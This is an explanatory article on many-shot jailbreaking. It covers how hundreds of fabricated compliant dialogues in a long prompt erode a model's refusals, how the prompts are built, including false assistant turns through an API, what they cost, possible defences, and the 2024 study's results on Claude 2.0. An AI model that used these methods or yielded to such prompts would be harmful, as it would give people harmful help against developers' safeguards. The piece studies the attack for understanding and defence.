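# Many-Shot Jailbreaking: How Hundreds of Fabricated Dialogues in One Prompt Override an AI Model's Refusals

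## What must a reader know about prompts, examples and refusals?

Many-shot jailbreaking is a method of getting a large language model to answer requests that its developer trained it to decline. The attacker writes a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, adds a real harmful request at the end, and sends the whole text to the model, which tends to continue the pattern and comply. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) named the attack and tested it on five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.0. The attack works entirely through the text of the prompt and changes nothing inside the model, so it helps to know what a model receives when someone sends it a message.

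### Tokens, windows and role tags

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at about four characters, or three quarters of a word. The word "red" can become a different token when it is capitalized or follows a space. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives about 3.5 characters per token for Claude models, so the same prompt has somewhat different lengths in tokens on different developers' models.

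Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model on the longer sequence. A 300-word reply takes about 400 rounds.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can consider at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and notes that both the prompt and the reply count towards the limit. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 English words. Several Claude models of 2026 have windows of a million tokens. Growth of this kind made room for hundreds of examples in one prompt.

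A model receives a chat as a single sequence of text, which Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates* describes as "still just a sequence of tokens". A formatting rule called the chat template joins the messages and inserts role tags, which show which parts came from the user and which from the assistant. Developers choose their own tags. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B descend from the same base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct wraps the user's messages in a pair of instruction markers, while Zephyr-7B puts a speaker label before each message. The template usually ends with the tag that opens an assistant message, and the model continues from there. If a programmer leaves that tag out, the model may extend the user's message instead of replying to it.

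The model did not necessarily write the text under the assistant's tag. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface through which programmers reach Claude models normally keeps no record between requests, so a program sends the entire conversation each time, and the earlier assistant turns "don't necessarily need to actually originate from Claude". A developer may have ordinary reasons to write these turns, such as showing the model the tone or format of a good answer, but an attacker can also fabricate them.

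Most current templates mark the boundaries between messages with special tokens that only the template can insert. If a user types a look-alike, the software converts it into ordinary text. A model could therefore, in principle, work out who wrote what from the special tokens alone. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, found that models also attribute text to a speaker based on its style, its meaning and formatting that merely resembles the real markers.

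### Learning from examples in the prompt

Given the prompt "sea, *la mer*; oysters, *huître*; window, *la fenêtre*; cheese", a capable model will most likely continue with *fromage*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses this prompt to illustrate in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task or behaviour from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers set by training that determine its output). The prompt contains no instruction to translate, but the pairs establish the task, because the most likely continuation of a list of English words with French translations is another French translation.

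Each complete example is a shot. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, established the standard terms for counting shots. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no examples, a one-shot prompt adds a single example, and a few-shot prompt contains as many as fit in the context window, which for GPT-3 usually meant between 10 and 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% in the few-shot setting. A many-shot prompt contains hundreds of examples or more. No exact number separates many-shot from few-shot, and Anil and colleagues prefer the newer term mainly because "few-shot" suggests a short prompt.

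The older way to adapt a model to a task was fine-tuning, in which a developer collects thousands of examples and trains the model further on them. Fine-tuning makes a lasting change to the model's weights, while in-context learning doesn't change them at all. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that a deployed model's weights stay frozen while it generates text. The word pairs therefore affect the model's output only while they are in the prompt.

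It is debatable whether "learning" is the right word. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model picks up a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. In the French example, recognition is much more likely, because three word pairs can't teach anyone French and can only indicate that French is wanted. Some theorists describe this as Bayesian inference, in which each example shifts the odds over what kind of text the prompt belongs to. Recognition is also the case that matters for jailbreaking, where the prompt only needs to point the model towards something it can already do.

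Larger models tend to learn better from examples in a prompt. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found that performance on most tasks improved fairly smoothly with size. The advantage of few-shot over zero-shot prompts also often widened as the models grew. *Agentic Large Language Models* states that in-context learning first emerged at around 100 billion parameters, which makes the onset sound sharper than it was in these original data.

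### What refusal training changes

A chat model goes through at least two stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, and it absorbs whatever the text contains, including recipes, chemistry and insults. The resulting model is a poor assistant, so developers fine-tune it on well-behaved conversations. They also commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank alternative replies and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they ranked higher.

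Refusal training happens in this later stage. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, until a refusal becomes by far the most probable reply to such a request. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reasons that because refusal is a learned behaviour, it may be sensitive to changes in prompting. Training on harmful requests also makes the model more likely to refuse requests that resemble them, including harmless ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked refusal probabilities during safety training and found that they reached about 10% on normal prompts in the early and middle phases. Developers therefore cannot simply strengthen refusal training until every attack fails.

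Refusal training does not seem to remove what a model learned in pretraining. Several kinds of evidence suggest this, though none is complete. *Localizing Safety Alignment* reviews experiments on a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that distinguishes prompts it refuses from prompts it answers. Suppressing this pattern reduced refusals, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. Because researchers could switch refusal on and off so easily, it appears to block the model's use of its knowledge without removing that knowledge. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) also cites earlier work in which training after pretraining changed the refusal direction but kept the model's representations of knowledge.

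*The Alignment Veto* (2025) compares the behaviour of versions of the open model OLMo-32B from successive stages of training. Refusals became more frequent with each stage, while the answers the model did give became more accurate, a result the paper calls "gating rather than erasure". The questions were about culture, not weapons or fraud, so the finding applies to harmful requests only by analogy. Accuracy would also have improved if the model had happened to refuse the questions it would have got wrong. The experiments on internal activity are less open to alternative explanations.

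A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful response out of a model trained not to give one. It doesn't change the model's weights, so unless the prompt supplied the harmful content, the model must already have had it. This inference is a little weaker for many-shot attacks than for short ones, because a prompt with hundreds of worked examples does supply some content. A jailbreak differs from a "prompt injection", in which someone plants instructions in a web page or email that a model will read on another person's behalf. In a jailbreak, the person sending the prompt is normally the one who wants the harmful answer.

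### Counting successes

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines it as

ASR = (responses under attack that violate the rules) ÷ (responses under attack that the testers evaluated)

and pairs it with a baseline, the same fraction for the same requests without the attack. The baseline matters because some models answer some harmful requests when asked plainly, and an attack deserves no credit for those.

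Researchers generally use another language model, called the judge, to decide which responses are harmful, because there are thousands to label. Anil and colleagues prompted Claude 2.0 with about a dozen hand-labelled examples to separate refusals from potentially harmful answers. Its labels matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test responses. Even an error rate this small matters when an attack rarely works. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, an attack that never works will appear to succeed 2% of the time.

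The test requests can also be misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticizes an earlier evaluation that reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, apparently the models' weakest area. The paper argues that many supposedly harmful test prompts are not harmful, in which case answering them is not a failure.

A success rate means little unless the reader knows how many attempts were made. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applies this formula to an attack that succeeds 1% of the time. The chance of at least one success is 1% with a single attempt, about 60% with 90 and about 98% with 400, although the attack is equally strong in each case. The same formula applies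 to a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, it has about a 60% chance of reporting at least one false success in 90 failed attempts.

### Measuring likelihood directly

The other measure avoids sampling altogether. Researchers take a harmful answer that they already have, place it after the prompt, and read off the probability that the model assigns to it. The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is minus the logarithm of that probability:

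NLL = −log P(answer | prompt)

An answer that is certain has an NLL of zero, and less likely answers have higher values. With natural logarithms, every tenfold rise in probability lowers the NLL by about 2.3. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Anil and colleagues add up the values for all the tokens in an answer and average the totals over many requests.

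In an invented example, a test has 100 yes-or-no questions where "yes" is the harmful answer, and every fourfold increase in the number of examples in the prompt makes "yes" ten times as probable. The researchers sample one answer to each question.

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the harmful answer | NLL | Expected harmful answers out of 100 | Chance that the measured success rate is 0% |
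|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 11.5 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 9.2 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 16 | 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 64 | 1% | 4.6 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 10% | 2.3 | 10 | under 0.01% |

Between 1 and 16 examples, the harmful answer becomes a hundred times more likely, and the NLL falls by the same amount at each step. Someone who looked only at success rates would probably record zero at 1, 4 and 16 examples and conclude that the attack did not work on this model. The later successes would then wrongly look like a sudden breakdown. Success rates also depend on the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens. If developers set it so low that the model nearly always produces the most probable answer, even the success rate in the last row of the table would be zero, because "no" is still nine times as likely as "yes".

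For any answer longer than a yes or a no, NLL reflects the probability of one exact wording, so no formula can turn it into a success rate. On one test set, in which the harmful answers are insults, Anil and colleagues report NLLs of around 100 and above. An NLL of 100 corresponds to a probability with 43 zeros after the decimal point, yet with enough examples in the prompt, the model insulted the user nearly every time. The probability is so small because it covers only one of the endless ways to phrase an insult. NLLs are also not comparable between test sets whose answers differ in length. The useful information is how the NLL changes as examples are added.

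The measure also depends on the developer disclosing the probabilities. Google DeepMind did not provide them for its models, so Anil and colleagues had to leave those models out of their comparison.

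## How did context windows of 100,000 tokens create the opening?

Researchers were already jailbreaking models with fabricated examples when many prompts had room for only a dozen or so. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes one version, the In-Context Attack. It has the same structure as a many-shot jailbreak, but the team used at most 20 examples. The examples didn't have to be on the same subject as the final request, so the team could reuse one set against different requests and models.

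### A few-shot attack that ran out of room

For the main test, Wei and colleagues drew 20 requests from AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful requests, and got answers to them by using a different jailbreak on the open model Vicuna. They then attacked GPT-4 and three open models with about 7 billion parameters each: Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen. They labeled the responses by searching for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and by using a judge model, and a person settled any disagreements between the two methods. They ran the procedure three times and averaged the results. They also tried the attack on HarmBench, a second collection of harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rates on AdvBench for all four models, and on HarmBench for GPT-4.

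| Examples in the prompt | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Qwen | GPT-4 | GPT-4 on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 11% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% | 12% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% | 32% |
| 15 | 89% | no room | 55% | 79% | 55% |
| 20 | no room | no room | no room | 81% | 65% |

Five examples had almost no effect on GPT-4, but ten got harmful answers to nearly half of the AdvBench requests. The change may have been less sudden than it looks, since success rates can hide a gradual rise in the probability of a harmful answer.

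The AdvBench results probably overstate the attack's effectiveness a little, since the examples came from the same collection as the test requests. HarmBench avoids that problem but has a higher baseline. GPT-4 answered 11% of HarmBench requests harmfully with no attack, and 20 examples raised that rate by 54 percentage points, compared with 81 on AdvBench.

Even so, 65% was well above HarmBench's published figures for other attacks on GPT-4. TAP, the best of those Wei and colleagues listed, reached 43%, and a similar method, PAIR, reached 39%. Both use a second language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly, whereas the In-Context Attack needs only one prompt per request. The paper first appeared in October 2023, but its current text cites work from 2024, including HarmBench, so the HarmBench results must be later additions. Some of the paper's other results may be too.

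The table has empty cells because the three open models had context windows of only 4,096 tokens. Fifteen examples fit and twenty did not, so an average example must have been roughly 200 to 270 tokens long. Llama-2 had room for only ten because its long system message (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) used up part of the window.

This limit protected some models more than others. Vicuna's success rate had nearly levelled off by the time the window was full, so a longer window would have made little difference. Llama-2's rate rose from 12% with five examples to 58% with ten, and was still climbing steeply when the experiment had to stop. A theorem in the same paper, which rests on strong simplifying assumptions, implies that jailbreaking a much safer model takes only moderately more examples. If that is even roughly right, the short window was limiting the attack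 on the models that resisted it best.

### From 9,000 tokens to a million

Wei and colleagues did not test Claude, which already had a longer window. Anthropic had expanded it from 9,000 tokens to 100,000, or about 75,000 words, in May 2023, five months before they published. To demonstrate the larger window, the company gave a Claude model the whole text of *The Great Gatsby*, about 72,000 tokens, with one line changed to make Mr. Carraway a software engineer. The model found the change in 22 seconds.

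Two more increases followed in November 2023. On the 6th, OpenAI launched a preview of GPT-4 Turbo with a window of 128,000 tokens, which Crouse (2023), in *OpenAI DevDay*, compared to 300 pages of a standard book. On the 21st, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) announced a window of 200,000 tokens, or more than 500 pages. In Anthropic's own chat product, only paying subscribers could use the full window.

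Google announced Gemini 1.5 on 15 February 2024. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted that the general release would accept 128,000 tokens and a limited preview a million, and that Google had promising research results with 10 million. In *What is a long context window?*, on Google's blog, Gartenberg (2024) described Gemini 1.5's context window as the longest of any large-scale foundation model up to then. Anthropic made a million tokens available to selected customers in March 2024. Anil and colleagues reported their attack with hundreds of examples the same year.

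Two years later, windows of this size were ordinary. Willison's *20 posts tagged “long-context”* dates the general release of a million-token window for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to March 2026. *The million token models*, from the newsletter aicentral, counts five leading models that reached a million tokens in a single quarter around then. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, all four of the company's latest models had million-token windows, including Haiku 5.5, the one it recommends for simple, high-volume work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for that model. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list 1,048,576 for Gemini 4 Carbon and about a million for models from Meta and DeepSeek.

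### How many exchanges fit

The number of examples an attacker can use is the length of the context window divided by the length of one exchange. A convenient length is 256 tokens, or about 190 English words for a request and its answer together. Wei and colleagues must have used exchanges close to that length.

4,096 ÷ 256 = 16

131,072 ÷ 256 = 512

The second figure assumes a window of 128K tokens where K means 1,024, as it often does in computing. OpenAI's window of 128,000 tokens gives 500. An actual attack has slightly less room because the final request and the model's reply also take up space.

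| Model | Date | Context window in tokens | Exchanges of 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 2,048 | 8 |
| The open models that Wei and colleagues attacked | 2023 | 4,096 | 16 |
| Claude, before the expansion | early 2023 | 9,000 | 35 |
| Claude, after the expansion | May 2023 | 100,000 | 390 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 128,000 | 500 |
| Claude 2.1 | November 2023 | 200,000 | 781 |
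| Gemini 1.5, limited preview | February 2024 | 1,000,000 | 3,906 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 1,048,576 | 4,096 |

Most of the relevant growth in context windows happened in 2023. At the start of that year, a prompt to Claude could hold a few dozen examples, which most people would still call few-shot prompting. By the end of the year, it could hold hundreds. A prompt with 512 exchanges runs to about 98,000 words, the length of a novel. Anthropic estimates that an average person needs at least five hours to read 100,000 tokens, so a human moderator would need most of a working day to read one such prompt.

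Price is not much of an obstacle. At the rates Anthropic and OpenAI listed in autumn 2026, 131,072 tokens of input cost about 52 cents on Claude Opus 5.5 and $1.31 on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI doubles its input rate for GPT-6 Astra once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, so filling the whole window costs about $21. By the time Anthropic published *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, it had dropped its surcharge on long prompts for those two models, so a 900,000-token request cost the same per token as a 9,000-token one.

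A model may also accept a long prompt and make poor use of it. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) tested 12 long-context models on two kinds of task. In one kind, a model could do well by finding the few examples most similar to the question, and the best models performed well with prompts of up to 64,000 tokens. The other kind required understanding all the examples together, and many models got much worse at it with only 16,000 tokens. Advertised windows still overstate what some models can do. Meta claims 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout, but aicentral reports independent tests in which its recall worsened beyond one million.

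The best models have improved a great deal since 2024. InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Astra for Coding and Computer Use* (2026) reports a score of 96.3% on prompts of 512,000 to a million tokens in MRCR, which tests whether a model can pick one item out of a long conversation full of similar ones.

A many-shot jailbreak may not need this much skill. The assistant complies in every example, so a model that loses track of half of them can still pick up the pattern from the rest. Poor recall over long prompts is therefore probably weak protection, but Zou and colleagues tested no harmful prompts, so their results can't settle the question.

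### What long windows were built for

Developers lengthened the window because customers had long documents. Anthropic's 2023 announcements list financial statements, legislation, technical manuals and codebases that customers could now submit in one piece. With a short window, a program has to split a document and search for the passages that seem relevant to a question. Anthropic argued that reading everything at once would probably work better when an answer depends on several parts of the text. The company also advertised conversations lasting hours or days. A legitimate prompt can therefore contain hundreds of exchanges between a user and an assistant, and a many-shot jailbreak has the same form.

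Researchers soon began to fill the space with examples, too. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) reviews this earlier work, which grew from experiments with about 2,000 examples in 2023 to prompts of 80,000 and then a million tokens in 2024. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) compared very long lists of examples with fine-tuning the model and with retrieving only the most relevant examples. On many tasks where a model chooses among a large number of labels, performance was still improving with thousands of examples in the prompt.

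One alternative was retrieval, where software picks out the examples most similar to each question and shows the model only those. Retrieval did very well when the prompt was short, but its advantage shrank as more examples became available. The other alternative was fine-tuning, which needed more data than prompting but could outperform it when there was enough. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) describes many-shot methods as performing comparably to fine-tuning. This is attractive to businesses, because they can get much of the benefit of retraining a model by pasting their own records into the prompt.

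More examples also help with tasks other than labelling. *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) tested how well models produce sequences of actions that reach a goal. On one set of problems, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 35% of the time with one example and 48% with 40, while GPT-4 started near zero and peaked at 43% with 200. In another result from these tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 77% with 400 examples. Some models benefit more than others. On a trip-planning task, GPT-4 did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro with a single example, but Gemini 1.5 Pro seemed to use additional ones more efficiently.

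Experiments by Bertsch and colleagues also suggested that performance improves because the model can draw on many examples when it answers, rather than because reading the examples together helps it understand each one better. Shuffling the examples mattered less in long prompts than in short ones, although grouping them by label hurt performance. If harmful examples behave the same way, an attacker would benefit from adding more of them without having to arrange them with much care, but the study covered only harmless tasks.

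Suppose a company wants to sort customers' emails by department. It pastes 500 old emails into a prompt, each followed by the name of the department that handled it, and adds a new email at the end. A chat model given only the new email would probably write the customer a polite reply, but after 500 examples it follows their pattern and names a department. The examples have overridden the model's usual behaviour, as the company wanted.

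A many-shot jailbreak has the same structure. The model would usually refuse, and the 500 examples show an assistant that complies. Neither the window nor the model's ability to continue a pattern depends on whether the pattern is harmless. But developers train models to refuse harmful requests and don't train them against naming departments, so a jailbreak would probably need more examples than an ordinary task of similar difficulty, and a long window has room for them. The window only limits how many examples an attacker can try. Room for 4,096 exchanges is not evidence that they would override a 2026 model's refusals.

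A developer who shortened the context window to block many-shot jailbreaking would also lose the long documents, the long conversations and the gains from many examples. The protection would still be partial, because the ten examples that produced harmful answers to 87% of the AdvBench requests on Vicuna fitted into 4,096 tokens.

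## What does a many-shot prompt consist of?

A many-shot prompt may begin with an instruction, before the invented exchanges and the real request. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* lays out the parts in that order and finishes with an empty assistant label, where the model's answer will go. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025), in *PANDAS*, describe the version without an instruction in a single line:

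prompt = ⟨d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, x⟩

Each *d* is an invented question and answer, *x* is the request the attacker wants answered, and the brackets mean the pieces are joined end to end.

Anil and colleagues filled the middle of the prompt with text from a "helpful-only" model, which was trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. It wrote hundreds of questions with compliant answers, each between a sentence and a few paragraphs long. The team shuffled these pairs, formatted them like a conversation with the model they were attacking, and added the real request. They used up to 256 pairs, and their prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. If the longest prompts had 256 pairs, each pair averaged about 270 tokens.

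The model under attack wrote none of the replies that appear under the assistant's name. Its own output begins only after the final request.

The optional instruction makes some published results harder to interpret. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* tested three instructions, ranging from safe to openly malicious. With the safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. With the malicious instructions, they were vulnerable at much shorter lengths too. The paper used one of the malicious instructions in its later experiments, so the success of those attacks can't be attributed to the examples alone.

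### A harmless version

Suppose someone wants a chat model to answer in verse without asking it to. They write 200 questions on everyday subjects, such as why leaves change colour or how long to boil an egg, and give each a short rhyming answer under the assistant's name. They end the prompt with another question, how to descale a kettle, and leave it unanswered.

On its own, the kettle question would probably get a numbered list. One rhyming example before it would be weak evidence of a pattern, because an ordinary assistant might rhyme once as a joke. Ten rhyming examples are hard to explain as a joke, so another rhyme is the most likely continuation.

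This could happen quickly. Suppose the odds that a conversation's assistant always rhymes start at one to a million, and that any other assistant rhymes one answer in a hundred. Each rhyming answer then multiplies the odds of the rhyming assistant by 100, so they rise to one to 10,000 after one example, one to 100 after two, even after three, and 100 to one in favour after four.

A language model doesn't carry out this sum explicitly, and it may need far more examples when its training favours a different answer. According to Anil and colleagues, a model will probably still refuse a harmful request if the prompt contains only a handful of exchanges.

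Further examples also help settle what the pattern is. If all 200 questions were about cooking, the pattern could be that the assistant rhymes about everything or only about food, and a final question about income tax might get an answer in prose. Questions on many subjects rule out the narrower interpretation. Harmful examples seem to work similarly, since Anil and colleagues found that they carried over to a new topic only when they were varied.

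### Typed dialogue and false turns

The simplest way to present the invented exchanges is to type them into one user message, with a label such as "User" or "Assistant" before each part. The chat template puts one set of genuine role tags around the whole message, and the typed labels inside remain ordinary text. Anyone with access to a chat window that accepts a long enough message can do this.

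An attacker using a programming interface can instead supply a false conversation history, with each invented question as a user message and each invented answer as an assistant message. The template then gives every message genuine tags, so the model receives much the same text as if it had written the answers itself. According to OpenAI's reference for programmers, assistant messages "are presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions".

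Consumer chat products don't normally let users supply false turns. Anil and colleagues therefore say the basic attack requires a programming interface and isn't possible in ChatGPT or Claude.ai. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) makes the same distinction but points out that text typed into a chat window can imitate an earlier conversation.

The papers don't always specify which form the researchers used. Anil and colleagues sent the dialogue as "a single query", and Ma and colleagues put it in a single input prompt, but both descriptions could also fit a history with genuine tags, which reaches the model as a single sequence. The standard prompts in the 2024 study used the same tags as the model's training, which is presumably why the team needed a programming interface. The attack also worked with altered tags.

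People who run an open model on their own computers don't face these restrictions, because they control every token of the input, including the special tokens that separate messages.

### What a provider can see and block

A company that runs a model on its own servers receives the entire prompt, whatever its form. It can measure the prompt's length, scan it for harmful content and look for repeated speaker labels. Anil and colleagues expected that providers might monitor these labels, which is partly why they tried other formats.

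Many commercial services also have safety filters that are separate from the model. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* excluded most models available only through a programming interface, because their built-in filters would have prevented direct analysis. It included Gemini 1.5 Pro because users can turn its filters off. Commercial services may therefore be harder to attack than results for unfiltered models suggest.

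When a prompt uses false turns, a provider could in principle check whether its model wrote the replies. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, criticize providers for trusting whatever history a customer's program sends, and propose two remedies. The provider could store every customer's conversations on its own servers, although this would be expensive. Or it could attach a cryptographic signature to the history, which would let it detect later changes without keeping a copy.

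OpenAI can now store a conversation and add each new message to it, and Anthropic is testing a similar feature in which a conversation expires five minutes after its last request. Both features are optional, so an attacker can still send a false history. A stored conversation can also contain fabricated messages, because OpenAI lets programmers start one with messages from elsewhere, up to 20 at a time, and these can include assistant messages.

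Programmers could once end a request to Anthropic's models with the opening words of the assistant's reply, and the model would continue from there. Anthropic's models released after the Claude 4.5 generation reject such requests. This doesn't block many-shot prompts, because they end with a message from the user.

Signatures would block false turns more reliably, but strictly requiring them would also stop developers from writing sample replies for legitimate purposes. Signatures would not stop dialogue typed inside a user's message, because the user really did write that message. For open models, Russinovich and Salem suggest changing the model so that it rejects a history without a valid signature. Someone with the weights could probably remove such a check with further training.

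### How other jailbreaks differ

Gradual persuasion also relies on earlier conversation, but the conversation is real. *Leveraging the Context through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) describes an attack that begins with harmless or only mildly suspicious questions and moves closer to the harmful request with each turn. The model's answers become context for the next question, so the attacker needs no invented replies and can work in an ordinary chat window. However, the attack fails if the model recognizes any of the preliminary questions as dangerous, whereas a many-shot prompt gives the model only one opportunity to refuse, at the end.

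In a role-play jailbreak, the attacker tells the model to act as a character without restrictions, or places the harmful request inside a fictional scene. Wei and colleagues group these with other handwritten templates that an attacker can attach to any request. They consider such templates rigid, whereas an attacker can easily vary or add to a set of examples. A many-shot prompt needs no instructions about how the model should behave, because the examples demonstrate the behavior.

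Ma and colleagues argue that examples and instructions both exploit a conflict between following instructions and safety. If a prompt forbids words of refusal, the model must either break that rule or give a harmful answer. A long record of an assistant obeying would create the same conflict implicitly, and the pressure to continue would grow with each exchange. As evidence, they cite the higher success rates that Anil and colleagues obtained with more examples. Those results fit their account, but they would also fit the simpler idea that the model is continuing a pattern, without any such conflict.

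Optimised strings are the least like ordinary writing. In the best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a program adds a string of characters to a harmful request and repeatedly changes the string to make a compliant answer more likely. It chooses the changes using gradients, which measure how small changes in the input would affect the model's output. Calculating gradients requires access to the model's weights. An attacker can run the search on an open model and try the resulting string on a closed one, but it may not work there.

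Wei and colleagues note that searching for an adversarial string takes hundreds of passes through a model, while an attack with examples takes only one. The strings also tend to look like gibberish, so a provider can often catch them with a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns very low probability. Invented exchanges are in normal language and would probably pass. Wei and colleagues call their attack stealthy for this reason, but their prompts were short. A prompt with 256 harmful exchanges may read naturally from sentence to sentence but still stand out for its length, repetition and subject matter.

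An attacker can also combine many-shot prompting with other jailbreaks. Anil and colleagues added other jailbreaks to each of their examples and got mixed results with optimised strings.

### What the attacker needs

A many-shot attack requires no access to the model's weights and no knowledge of how the model works. The attacker must be allowed to send very long prompts, which usually requires a paid account.

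The prompts themselves are cheap, though model-written answers cost extra. At the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing* from late 2026, 70,000 tokens of input cost 28 cents on Claude Opus 5.5. At OpenAI's rates, the same input costs less than a cent on GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the GPT-6 family.

Repeated attempts can cost even less, because the examples can stay the same while the final request changes. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and cached. On Opus 5.5, the first 70,000-token prompt would cost about 35 cents, including the caching charge, and each one that followed within a few minutes would cost about 1.4 cents. A hundred requests would cost less than $2, compared with $28 at the full rate.

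The harmful examples take more work to produce. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* argues that the effort of producing hundreds of question-and-answer pairs limits the attack's practical use. This obstacle was probably modest even in 2025, when the paper appeared. The paper took its own examples from public datasets, and Ma and colleagues generated theirs with open models that had no safety restrictions. Anil and colleagues used a model that wasn't public, but they expected that open ones would also work. Harmful examples may not always be necessary, since *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* had some success with harmless or meaningless text, although those prompts also contained a malicious instruction.

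An attacker who can generate hundreds of harmful answers already has a model that produces them, so the attack is mainly worthwhile when the target model knows more or reasons better than that model. Someone who wants insults or a crude scam email has little reason to use the attack.

Accurate examples are also hard to get for the most dangerous requests. Anil and colleagues give the example of someone who wants help with a biological weapon but has no information on the subject. This person can't write the examples, and an unrestricted model may not know enough to supply them. They would have to use examples on other subjects and hope that the target model's compliance carried over.

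## What did the 2024 study test and find?

Anil and colleagues studied many-shot jailbreaking as a simple example of the weaknesses that long context windows might create. Most of the 34 authors worked at Anthropic, and they ran most of the experiments on the company's Claude 2.0. They measured the attack's success rate, fitted a curve to its growth, and then varied the model's size and the examples' topic and format. They also tested several defences, with mixed results.

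### The test questions

The set called the malicious use cases contains the requests closest to what an attacker would want. The researchers used their helpful-only model to generate about 10,000 questions that break the usage policies of large AI developers, giving it a summary of each policy and a few sample questions. They then read 200 questions from each of four categories and confirmed that a direct answer could be harmful. The reported results cover violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods.

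The personality questions are milder. They are yes-or-no questions from an existing collection that test for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, and the harmful answer is the one a person with the trait would give. For a third set, called opportunities to insult, the team took 568 ordinary questions that people had written for an earlier project, including one about Cantonese opera. The harmful answer in this set is an abusive reply.

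The malicious use cases are the best guide to how dangerous the attack was, because the personality questions and the insults don't involve dangerous information. A model that claims to feel no remorse or insults someone's new guitar departs from its training without helping anyone commit a crime.

Claude 2.0 judged the replies to the malicious use cases and also looked for rude or mean passages in the replies to the ordinary questions. It didn't check whether answers in the malicious use cases were accurate, so plausible-sounding instructions that would never work still counted as successes. The rates below show how often the model answered and probably overstate how often it would have helped a criminal.

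### Success rates on Claude 2.0

The table gives the attack success rates on the malicious use cases.

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful content | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
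| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

With up to eight examples, Claude 2.0 refused almost everything, and the judge's error rate of about 2% could account for the few apparent successes. Success rates climbed quickly from 32 examples onwards. Three categories showed no sign of a plateau, but the rate for discrimination barely rose between 128 and 205 examples, despite Anil and colleagues' report of no plateau.

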